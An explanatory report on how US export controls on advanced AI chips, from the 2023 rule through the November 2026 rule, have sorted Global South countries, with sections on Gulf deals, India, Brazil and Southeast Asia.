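# How US AI chip export controls split Global South countries

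## How have US chip rules sorted developing countries?

US export controls limit which foreign buyers can get the most powerful AI chips, and on what terms. They began in October 2022 as a measure against China. A year later the US government extended them to dozens of other countries, many of them poor or middle-income, and it has changed the list since. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the rules. Where they apply, the seller needs an export licence for the particular shipment, which BIS can grant, refuse or make conditional.

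An October 2023 rule required licences for AI chip exports to countries on certain older US lists. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required them worldwide, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. For the next eighteen months, exporters again needed licences only for countries on the older lists. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has also required licences for five named countries, including Brazil.

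### The chips and the reach of American law

An AI chip is a processor that carries out many simple multiplications at once, which make up most of the computation needed to train and run an AI model. Data centres hold thousands of these chips, and the processing power they supply is called compute. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the best-known ones. Newer chips have long overtaken its H100, which dates from 2022, but analysts still measure other hardware in "H100-equivalents".

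American rules set limits in a different unit, total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,978 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,978 × 8 = 15,824. The stronger of the two classes of controlled chip starts at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. Dividing any TPP limit in the rules by 15,824 converts it to a number of H100s.

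Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of Nvidia's chips, and a server shipped from Taiwan to Dubai may never enter the United States. US export rules still apply to it through a foreign direct product rule, which covers a product made abroad if it comes directly from certain American technology or software, or from a factory whose essential equipment does. Each such rule has a product scope, which fixes the goods it covers, and a second scope, which fixes the destinations, uses or users, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). Almost every advanced chip factory depends on American design software and production machinery, so the product scope covers nearly all advanced AI chips. Since 2023, the argument has been about which destinations and users the rules should cover.

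### Who belongs to the Global South

"Global South" is a loose political name for developing countries, with no legal status in US export law and no agreed membership. The closest thing to a membership list is that of the Group of 77, a coalition that developing countries founded at the United Nations in 1964 and that now has more than 130 members. These include India, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. Singapore and the six Gulf monarchies (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) also belong, although all seven are high-income countries.

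For chips, it makes sense to count rich countries as part of the Global South, although one could object that a category containing both Qatar and Haiti explains very little. The rich members are the ones with the money for large data centres, and excluding them would leave out several of the countries that American officials have worried about most.

### October 2023: old lists for a new purpose

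BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a licence for advanced chips going to any country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country also belonged to group A:5 or A:6, which hold allies and other favoured partners. The rule took effect on 17 November 2023, and its declared target was China's military modernisation. BIS had drawn up the country groups much earlier for other reasons: D:1 reflects general national security concerns, D:4 concerns missile technology, and D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

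That history explains a sorting that otherwise looks odd. The six Gulf monarchies needed licences for AI chips because they were on the missile list, D:4, along with Egypt, Jordan and Pakistan. Vietnam, Laos and Mongolia needed them because they were in D:1. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Kenya and Nigeria appear in no D group in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the table that assigns every country to its groups. A company in Nairobi could therefore order H100s without a US licence, while a company in Riyadh needed one.

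A licence requirement still allows exports that BIS approves. For most of the countries concerned, including the Gulf states, BIS applied a presumption of approval, meaning that it would grant an application unless it found a reason not to. For D:5 countries and Macau, it applied a presumption of denial. D:5 includes some of the poorest countries in the world, such as Haiti, Somalia, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which faced the same presumption as China and Russia.

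The 2023 rule also restricted sales based on ownership. A company needed a licence wherever it took delivery if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in São Paulo therefore needed a licence for chips that a Brazilian-owned company in the same city could buy without one.

### The AI Diffusion Rule: three tiers

BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden presidency. For the stronger class of chip, the rule replaced the test by country group with a worldwide licence requirement, then relaxed that requirement to varying degrees. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes the result as a three-tier framework, and the tier labels are still used.

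Tier 1 consisted of 18 close allies, whose own companies could buy chips for domestic use almost without limit. Twelve were in western and northern Europe, and the others were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. None belonged to the Group of 77. Tier 3 consisted of D:5 plus Macau, so Haiti and South Sudan kept the status the 2023 rule had given them. All other countries were in Tier 2, including India, Brazil, all six Gulf monarchies, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and most of Africa. Tier 2 also included Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel, so it was not simply a class for developing countries, although most developing countries were in it.

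What Tier 2 meant in practice depended on three numbers.

The best-known limit was a cap on licensed sales to each Tier 2 country of 790,000,000 TPP from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. BIS's policy was to presume approval for sales within the cap and refuse those beyond it. A government that made an agreement with Washington could double its allowance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Export Controls*. The cap didn't depend on a country's size, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same allowance as Bahrain, with fewer than two million.

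Small orders were exempt from both the licence requirement and the cap. The exemption covered up to 26,900,000 TPP a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s (26,900,000 ÷ 15,824). That was plenty for a university or hospital group and enough for a young AI company to start with, but far less than a large commercial data centre would need.

The remaining figure, 7%, applied to large cloud companies based in the United States or another Tier 1 country. With a general approval from BIS, such a company could build across Tier 2 without a licence for each shipment, as long as it placed no more than 7% of its total AI compute in any one Tier 2 country and no more than 25% outside Tier 1. These chips did not count towards the country cap. A company with a million H100-equivalents worldwide could therefore have put 70,000 of them in India, more than the country's entire allowance for ordinary buyers.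 Companies with headquarters in Tier 2 could apply for a similar status, with a separate ceiling that rose over time to about 320,000 H100-equivalents, but they had to meet the same security requirements first. The cap of 50,000 thus mainly constrained locally owned firms without any approved status, and did much less to limit the total compute a country could host.

### May 2025: a rule on the books that nobody enforced

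The Diffusion Rule took effect on publication, but BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources* explained that sellers had 120 days, until 15 May 2025, before they had to comply with most of it. On 13 May, after protests from industry and American partners, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime, so the tiers never governed a sale.

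Formal repeal took another eighteen months, and until then every country still legally needed a licence. But according to BIS's notice in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the agency enforced the requirement only for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 (again excluding members of A:5 and A:6) and for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. In practice, this restored the 2023 sorting, with the Gulf subject to the requirement and India and Brazil free of it. However, an Indian buyer's exemption now depended on BIS choosing not to enforce the rule, a choice the agency can reverse more easily than it can rewrite a regulation.

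Some exporters evidently thought the announcement lifted more restrictions than it did. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026, answered questions about whether Chinese-owned companies outside China still needed licences. They did, because that requirement dated from 2023 and the Diffusion Rule had only moved it to another part of the regulations.

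On 10 July 2026 BIS took the UAE off the missile list and put it in A:5, the country group with the most favourable treatment. Under the general formula, that move would have ended the licence requirement for chips. BIS kept the requirement anyway and excused only UAE government agencies, two Emirati AI companies (G42 and its affiliate Core42) and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, with their subsidiaries. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), a UAE company that is not on the approved list gains nothing from the new status. From then on, sellers had to check the buyer's name as well as the country group to know whether an order from the UAE needed a licence.

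### November 2026: five countries by name

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) finally repealed the Diffusion Rule when it took effect on 19 November 2026. It restored the licence requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 to the text of the regulations and added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, all members of the Group of 77.

BIS gave the same reason for all of them, "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion means passing controlled chips on to a buyer whom the rules bar, usually in China. The older groups were based on different kinds of reasons. BIS included Brazil and Singapore in November 2026 even though Brazil belongs to the international regimes that restrict missile and nuclear exports, and Singapore is in A:6, one of the groups that normally exempt a country from the chip licence requirement.

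The licence requirement has a large exception for chips going to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the seller files certain reports. An American cloud company can keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia or Brazil without a licence, while a Malaysian or Brazilian competitor has to apply for one. The Diffusion Rule's 7% allowance similarly favoured Tier 1 companies, but they needed BIS's approval first and then faced a ceiling. BIS's stated terms for the November exception include no comparable ceiling.

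The Secretary of Commerce can add a country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS has also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face consequences ranging from import restrictions to a lower status in the export control system. A country outside the five therefore has a reason to police its own chip trade, even though its buyers need no licence today.

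The other main part of the rule applies worldwide, and it concerns remote access, which means renting the use of chips in someone else's data centre instead of buying them. Since 2009 BIS had taken the view that renting out computing power was not an export, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. A Chinese company that could not import H100s could lawfully rent them in Johor or Jakarta. Now a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that gives companies based in D:5 or Macau, or their subsidiaries, access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. In H100s:

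12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore serve Chinese-headquartered customers with up to about 758 H100s before the control applies. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting work between sites, because Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the control covers "linked data centers", facilities that share work over a network as if they were one. An operator that buys chips for local customers and later reassigns them to a Chinese one must itself get a licence. Data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain one. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies run, are exempt.

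### One order under four sets of rules

Suppose a locally owned company wants 2,000 H100s for a data centre in its own country. It has no special approval from BIS and no large Chinese customers. The order comes to 2,000 × 15,824 = 31,648,000 TPP. How US chip rules treat the order depends on where the company is and when it places the order.

| Rules | India | Brazil | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 rule | No licence | No licence | Licence, with approval presumed |
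| AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Licence, counted against the cap | Licence, counted against the cap | Licence, counted against the cap |
| Non-enforcement from May 2025 | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| November 2026 rule | No licence | Licence | Licence, very probably |

Under the Diffusion Rule, the order would have been about 300 chips too large for the small-order exemption and would have used 4% of the national cap in any of the three countries. A buyer could have avoided needing a licence by taking 1,700 chips in one calendar year and the remaining 300 in the next.

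Unlisted Emirati companies very probably still need a licence for chips as strong as the H100, but the drafting leaves some doubt. In July 2026 BIS kept this requirement by continuing to enforce the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement in the UAE, and in November it abolished the worldwide requirement. But BIS described the five new countries as an addition to the current licence requirements, and it had reaffirmed the UAE's only four months before. It is very unlikely that BIS meant to free these companies in a rule meant to tighten control.

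India's "no licence" has had a condition since November. The sale needs a licence if the seller knows that the Indian company will let Chinese-headquartered customers use more than about 758 (38%) of its 2,000 chips.

Only the Diffusion Rule treated India, Brazil and the UAE alike, placing them and most of the Group of 77 below the 18 allies. The rules before and after it divided these countries in different ways. In 2023, India and Brazil could buy AI chips without US permission, while the Gulf states needed it. In November 2026, Brazil began to need permission too, although its country group had not changed.

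The rules hardly changed for two groups of developing countries. Kenya, Nigeria and many others outside the D groups needed no licence under any rule that BIS enforced, while Haiti, South Sudan and the other embargoed countries needed one in every period. The main changes affected the countries in between, which had the means to build large data centres and which US officials saw as posing some risk of passing chips or computing power to China. Several of these countries have also bargained over their terms, and the Gulf states were among the first to try.

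## What did the Gulf states and India obtain by negotiation?

In 2025 the UAE and Saudi Arabia obtained licences for tens of thousands of advanced American chips. In 2026 the UAE also obtained a licensing exemption for its government and some named companies. India obtained fewer written commitments, but it also needed fewer, because Indian companies could buy chips freely once BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. Public evidence accounts for far fewer chips reaching the Gulf by the end of 2026 than were announced in 2025.

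### How a licence becomes a bargaining tool

A licence requirement lets Washington demand concessions in return for approving a sale, or delay its decision. BIS's stated policy since 2023 was to presume approval for the Gulf, but delay still puts pressure on buyers because a data centre that waits months for its chips loses money.

In return, Washington may ask for concessions unrelated to chips. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, listed possible demands including tariff cuts, higher military spending, divestment from China and lighter regulation of American technology companies.

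The Biden administration had already bargained with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. According to the law firm Steptoe, US officials made chip deals with G42 in 2024 conditional on new security measures and fewer partnerships with Chinese technology firms. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials took months to help broker an agreement between G42 and Microsoft, and they never reached the broader agreement they wanted with the UAE government.

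### Promises in May 2025, licences in November

President Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025, the same week BIS announced it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. During the visit the UAE unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt (GW) AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States, according to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*. G42 is developing the 1 GW cluster at its centre, Stargate UAE, with American partners. Nvidia is to supply the cluster with GB300s, chips from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100.

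Reuters reported at the time that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. BIS's later notice in the Federal Register cites the May 2025 framework but gives no quantities. If the Reuters figures are right, 400,000 of the chips each year would belong to American companies, which could use them to serve customers anywhere.

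Saudi Arabia's buyer is Humain, a state-backed company the kingdom launched that same month. Nvidia announced that Humain would install several hundred thousand Nvidia AI chips, known as graphics processing units (GPUs), over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s.

The licences took another six months. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to G42 and Humain, as Pietsch reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025). Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish in detail.

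A GB300 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so each approval was equivalent to over 70,000 H100s. Under the Diffusion Rule, all the buyers without approved status in each country would have shared 50,000 until the end of 2027. The rule would have barred G42 and Humain from such orders only if they lacked that status. Steptoe described both companies as barred, but by its own account a Gulf company with approved status could have bought 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and up to 270,000 in 2026. The deals therefore spared the two companies BIS's approval process under that rule, but did not clearly bring them more chips than the process would have allowed.

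On the day of the approvals, Humain announced plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia products over three years, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. The licence covered at most 6% of that. Humain was also expanding into data centres in the United States, where it would need no export licence, so the 600,000 may not all be meant for Saudi Arabia. Fortune (2025) reported a separate plan with Amazon for 150,000 chips in a Saudi "AI Zone". The two totals may well overlap, so adding them could exaggerate the plans.

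### What the UAE gave in return

The Gulf states' clearest concession was money. Export licences for the UAE required it to invest one dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The UAE also made a general pledge of $1.4 trillion over ten years, and Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion, which its crown prince raised to almost $1 trillion in November 2025. These far larger pledges cover many other industries, so they are a poor measure of what the chips cost.

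The 2026 US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, then improved the UAE's position. Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years, and after the campaign began they approached the White House directly. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, presents the licence exemption of July 2026 as a reward for Emirati help in the war. BIS's notice in the Federal Register supports that reading because it cites the UAE's "key role" in the operation, along with Emirati investment and improvements in the country's export controls.

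The exemption for UAE government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations. BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati company, and to decide within 30 days whether to exempt any other company that asks.

The exemption expires on 6 April 2027 for G42, the UAE's leading AI company, and its affiliate Core42, unless they become US companies by then or persuade BIS to approve them again. BIS did not explain in the notice what would qualify them as US companies. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company owned mainly by American investors, according to The Jerusalem Post.

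The public terms contain much less about China. The Carnegie Endowment had urged Washington to require the Gulf states to stop investing in Chinese AI and semiconductor companies in exchange for chips. BIS set no such condition in its July rule, although its general restrictions on military and other sensitive end uses still apply. The unpublished security requirements may go further.

Saudi Arabia obtained no comparable exemption. It remains on the missile list, so Humain still needs licences. American companies building there also need them, although the November 2026 rule generally exempts such companies in Brazil.

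### Chips delivered by the end of 2026

There is no known public total for chip deliveries to either the UAE or Saudi Arabia. One of the few firm figures comes from Microsoft, which said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s (the H100's predecessor) in the UAE. Those chips arrived under licences from the Biden administration, before the May 2025 agreements could have had any effect. Microsoft also said it had received licences in September for the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s.

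In Saudi Arabia, chips from AMD, Nvidia's American rival, were serving Humain's customers by August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Humain's plans with Nvidia had become more specific and perhaps more modest. In October the two companies announced about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts (MW) of capacity, with installation starting in the last quarter of 2026 and larger deployments from mid-2027, as Hancock reports. Of that capacity, 50 MW is for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

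Humain's financing suggests that electricity now limits the company as much as export licences do. In November it signed two loans worth up to $667 million with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million is for GPUs drawing about 25 MW, and up to $373 million is for substations and power lines that could eventually supply 1 GW, forty times what those GPUs draw.

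In the UAE the obstacle is physical danger. Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres there in March 2026, and a month later Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate as a target. In *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, Stan (2026) relays a Reuters report, based on six unnamed people, that by September the UAE was redrawing the single Stargate campus as a network of smaller sites, some of them underground. Reuters could not establish whether the government had approved the new plan or how it would affect the schedule. In late October, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes, 2026) still reported that Stargate UAE's first 200 MW, a fifth of the planned cluster, was expected to start operating in 2026.

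### India: relief without a chip deal

India was placed in Tier 2 and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, was one of the partners, along with Israel, that complained about being left out of the most favoured group. Carnegie also expected India to reach the 50,000-chip cap quickly and recommended a higher allowance. When BIS decided not to enforce the rule, the cap no longer applied to any country, so India got relief without a chip agreement of its own.

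Indian buyers have used that freedom. The IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, subsidises researchers and start-ups that rent chips from private data centres. By the end of 2025 the government counted more than 38,000 GPUs in the scheme, against an original target of 10,000. The count combines chips of different makes and performance, so it can't be converted exactly into a number of H100s, and it excludes chips that private companies have bought for themselves.

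Chips came up in India's trade talks with Washington mainly as something for India to buy. In a February 2026 joint statement on an interim trade agreement, the two governments said they would greatly increase trade in technology products, including GPUs and other data centre equipment. India said it intended to buy $500 billion of American goods over five years. The statement did not specify a number of chips or protect India against a future licence requirement.

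India's older defence ties may have helped it more. The United States named India a major defence partner in 2016, and in 2018 BIS placed it in A:5, the favoured country group that the UAE joined in July 2026. Emirati officials cited India's treatment as a precedent when they made their own case, according to The Jerusalem Post.

These ties might help explain why India is not among the five countries that BIS named in November 2026. BIS explains in its summary of the rule why it named those five, but not why it left out any other country. Defence ties, the trade talks and a lower estimate of smuggling through India are all plausible reasons, but choosing between them is guesswork. Favoured status alone does not keep a country off the list, since Singapore had it and was still named.

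Washington has less to offer a country that needs no licence, but it can threaten to require one. The Commerce Secretary's power to add countries to the November list makes that threat easier to carry out. The Carnegie Endowment suggested that Washington ask India to lower trade barriers, switch from Russian to American oil and gas, and crack down on chip smuggling.

### The plan to charge everyone

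In early 2026 the Commerce Department considered turning the Gulf arrangement into a general rule. Tom's Hardware describes a proposal with three levels. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would get a quick review. For larger orders, the buyer would need the department's permission before applying for a licence, and would have to disclose its business activities and possibly accept inspections. A company planning 200,000 or more GB300s in one country would have to commit to investing in American AI infrastructure, and its government would have to give Washington security assurances.

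The proposal would also have applied to the 18 close allies, and India would again have needed licences for big orders. The department confirmed that it was discussing how to formalise the approach behind its "historic Middle East agreements", but said it would not return to the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

If a dollar-for-dollar investment term were extended to other countries, their companies would have to raise twice the capital to buy AI hardware. This is far easier for Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds than for an Indian or Kenyan start-up. Tom's Hardware calculated that the term would make the hardware twice as expensive, but this overstates the cost, because an investor in an American data centre owns an asset that may earn a return. The high threshold would have protected small buyers from the investment term, though not from licensing.

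No such worldwide scheme had taken effect by the end of November 2026. BIS's rule that month instead kept licensing mainly to listed countries.

### Separate deals or common rules?

A few days before Trump's Gulf tour, the Carnegie Endowment warned that if the administration replaced common rules with country-by-country bargaining, officials would face dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions. It argued that they would either make lopsided deals, giving away valuable technology for illusory trade concessions, or create a backlog that unintentionally stopped exports. Carnegie preferred a simpler version of the tiers, with better terms for partners such as India and a clear path to a higher tier.

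The administration wanted American companies to sell widely to partners, under security conditions. According to Steptoe's summary, critics of the Diffusion Rule argued that restricting the middle group of countries would push them towards China and deprive American companies of customers.

The backlog has not appeared on the scale Carnegie feared, mainly because the administration never imposed the worldwide licensing that would have caused it. BIS estimated in the Federal Register that the UAE's new status, which covers many goods besides chips, would eliminate only about 50 licence applications a year. Even so, two companies that both governments wanted to supply waited six months for approval. Licensing for five more countries will test BIS's capacity more.

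Many terms of the deals remain secret, which makes it harder to judge whether the deals were lopsided. The United States gained investment, a wartime partner's goodwill and probably most of the computing capacity on the Abu Dhabi campus for its own companies. These gains are more substantial than the soybean purchases that the Carnegie Endowment gave as an example of a bad trade. But the United States did not publicly obtain the break with Chinese AI investment that Carnegie considered worth demanding. Critics quoted by The Jerusalem Post raise other objections. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, doubts that the UAE has shown it can keep a data centre secure. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic member of Congress, suspects that financial ties between Tahnoon and Trump influenced the decision. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

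The Gulf's purchases fit the administration's case for selling widely, since both G42 and Humain are building on American chips. But the Emiratis had sought those chips for years under tighter rules, so looser rules were hardly necessary to win them as customers. The administration also retreated from selling widely in November 2026, when it added five countries to the licence list.

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the G42 and Humain deals should survive the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026 because they are based on government-to-government agreements. Congress is less predictable, and that month the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, urged it to pass several bills tightening chip controls.

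Carnegie's most accurate prediction, about countries outside the deals, was that smuggling would move whenever Washington closed a route, and that new controls would follow each time. It expected smuggling to shift from the Gulf and Central Asia to Southeast Asia, and then perhaps to India or Latin America. Eighteen months later, BIS named four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil.

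## How have Brazil and Southeast Asia responded to the controls?

In its first public response to the November 2026 rule, Brazil's government said it was assessing the effects. By early December it was negotiating to install Huawei equipment in federal data centres, though it had been dealing with Huawei for years before the rule. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had offered some cooperation on export controls before November, but BIS still listed them. The public evidence of diversion is much stronger for some of the five countries than for others, and BIS has published none for Brazil.

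### Brazil's supercomputer now needs American permission

Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported the government's assessment on 17 November, a day after BIS released the rule. Staff at the science and foreign ministries were blunter when they spoke anonymously in Folha's *Compra de supercomputador de IA por Lula dependerá de aval* (2026), objecting that it made no sense to treat a government as a suspected smuggler. The science ministry did not comment.

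The staff were talking about a planned public supercomputer for training AI models. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who won re-election in October, announced it on 20 August for Macaíba, in the north-east. It should rank among the ten most powerful in the world. The tender puts the price at R$959 million, about $174 million. Folha found that the tender's wording left only two realistic chip suppliers, the American companies Nvidia and AMD. The French company Bull also builds AI supercomputers, but with American-designed chips that fall under the same US rules.

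Brazil wants the machine partly to depend less on other countries. LNCC (2026), the national scientific computing laboratory running the project, warned in the tender's terms that relying on foreign computing infrastructure raises costs and could create technological dependence in a strategic field. Owning the machine would still help reduce that dependence, even if Washington has to approve the purchase. A foreign cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas Brazil would need a US licence mainly for delivery and later for upgrades and some spare parts.

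The rule did not cause the project's delays. *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the laboratory's support foundation had already moved the deadline for bids from 8 October to 4 November. On 29 October, 18 days before BIS released the rule, the foundation suspended the tender to revise the technical specifications. Bidders will get 35 working days once it reissues the documents, so the choice of supplier will probably slip into 2027 (Queiroz, 2026, *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*). Delivery could take another 520 days. This schedule leaves time to apply for a licence, although bidders must now allow for the risk of a refusal.

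Brazilian researchers might be able to start work without an export licence. The winning bidder must provide at least 5% of the promised computing capacity remotely before the machine is installed, and the tender does not clearly require that this capacity be in Brazil. If the remote capacity is in an existing data centre abroad, the new licence requirement for shipments to Brazil would not apply.

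BIS will review each application case by case. It will consider how well Brazil's export controls work and how far Brazil cooperates with American enforcement. The Trump administration has criticised those controls. Bjorn Beam, a former CIA officer at the consultancy Arcano Research, told Folha that the State, Defense and Energy departments can review an application and that the president decides if they disagree. Beam expects Washington to approve a government research machine with clear limits on who may use it, but to demand concessions. Brazil would then be in a similar position to the Gulf states in 2025, but with less money to offer.

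### Why is Brazil on the list?

Queiroz (2026) points out in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* that BIS names no Brazilian company in the rule and gives no example of diversion in Brazil. American agencies may have intelligence they prefer not to publish, but unless they publish it, nobody outside the US government can check whether the risk in Brazil is higher than normal.

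The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason for the permission requirement is a data centre under construction at Pecém, a port in the north-eastern state of Ceará. TikTok announced in December 2025 that it would invest more than R$200 billion in the project, with the Brazilian companies Omnia and Casa dos Ventos as partners. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is based in China, so American officials could see Pecém as a new place for a Chinese company to use chips that it cannot import.

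This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because BIS can control most of what might happen at Pecém without listing Brazil. If ByteDance buys the chips itself, the seller needs a licence under a rule in force since 2023. If a Brazilian company buys them and lets ByteDance use more than about 758 H100-equivalents, the new worldwide limit on remote access applies.

The exemption for recommender systems may leave a gap in the remote access limit. TikTok's central business is choosing which videos to show, so some of the computing at Pecém might be exempt. A licence requirement for Brazil would still let BIS control chips sold to a Brazilian owner of the site. BIS has not given this as its reason, and it may have other motives, including Brazil's dealings with Huawei and President Trump's poor relations with Lula.

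### The dispute over American-owned buyers

The rule's exception for companies with an American headquarters or parent puts Brazilian companies at a disadvantage in their own country. Their American-owned competitors don't need a licence as long as BIS gets monthly reports on the chips, their quantities and their recipients.

The difference matters even if BIS approves every Brazilian application. A data centre developer usually borrows money and signs up customers before the chips arrive, and both lenders and customers want to know the delivery date. Queiroz argues that the rule could also distort Redata, Brazil's tax incentive scheme for data centre investment. Brazilian companies could qualify for the incentives and still face an obstacle that their American-owned rivals avoid. Brazil would then give up tax revenue to support an industry in which US rules favour American owners.

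The exception is reasonable in that US authorities can inspect, fine and prosecute a company based in the United States far more easily than one based in Brazil, and a large American cloud provider has a lot to lose. However, being based in the United States is weak evidence that a company is honest. In November 2025 US prosecutors charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, allegedly using a front company in Florida. Meanwhile, a Brazilian company with a clean record cannot qualify for the exception by offering to file the same monthly reports. BIS could have opened the exception to any buyer willing to accept reporting and inspections, the measures that reduce the risk of diversion.

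### Did the rule push Brazil towards Huawei?

The magazine Veja reported on 3 December that Serpro, the Brazilian federal government's IT company, had finished testing Huawei equipment and was negotiating its installation in the government's digital infrastructure (Machado da Costa, 2026, *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial*). Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, also designs the Ascend AI chips, China's best-known alternative to Nvidia's.

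Serpro's tests seem to have begun before the rule's release, though their start date is unclear. The Veja report came only 17 days after the release. If the rule had prompted the tests, Serpro would have had to obtain the equipment, set it up and finish testing it in that time, which is possible but would be quick for a state company.

Brazil's interest in Huawei predates the rule. Serpro signed a cloud partnership with Huawei's Brazilian subsidiary in 2021, and in 2025 it described a government cloud that ran on equipment from Amazon, Google and Huawei under Brazilian management. Patrick reported in *Huawei is considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America* that, before the rule appeared, Huawei was also studying whether to use its newest Ascend chips in its Latin American cloud. The rule may still have made Serpro keener to conclude a deal.

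The largest Huawei project also predates the rule. On the day he announced the supercomputer, Lula said Huawei would lead construction of a R$1.28 billion computing campus in Rio de Janeiro for RNP, the national research network. He presented the campus as a way to avoid depending on a single country, according to Folha's *IA chinesa avança no Brasil com preço da nuvem 40% menor* (2026). RNP and Huawei were still settling the terms of their agreement in mid-November.

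Brazil apparently wants Chinese hardware as well as American. Esther Dweck, the minister responsible for public management, described plans for two AI supercomputers in an interview summarised by Nassif (2026) in *Exclusivo*. The more powerful one would use Nvidia technology. The other would use Huawei's, and the company would transfer technology to Brazil.

Dweck also said Huawei helps Brazil bargain with other cloud companies. When the government asked foreign cloud companies to place their equipment inside state-owned data centres, Huawei agreed at once, which put pressure on the others. American companies became more flexible after Trump returned to office, Dweck said, partly because they feared losing foreign markets.

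The two purchases could conflict. Alcides Peron, a professor of international relations at the University of Campinas, told Folha that Brazil would have to explain its Huawei contract when it sought American approval for the supercomputer. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips without authorisation could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. If Serpro installs those models, it may still be using hardware that the US government claims the right to control.

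### Four Southeast Asian countries with different problems

Singapore is Southeast Asia's established data centre hub, with more than 1.4 GW of capacity in 2024, according to its government. It stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because of their demand for land and power, and much of the growth moved across the border to the Malaysian state of Johor. The research firm DC Byte put Johor's capacity at 1.6 GW in 2024, including sites planned or under construction, up from about 10 MW in 2021. Indonesia and Thailand had a few hundred megawatts each. These figures are two years old and cover data centres of every kind, so they are a better guide to where the industry was growing than to how many AI chips each country has.

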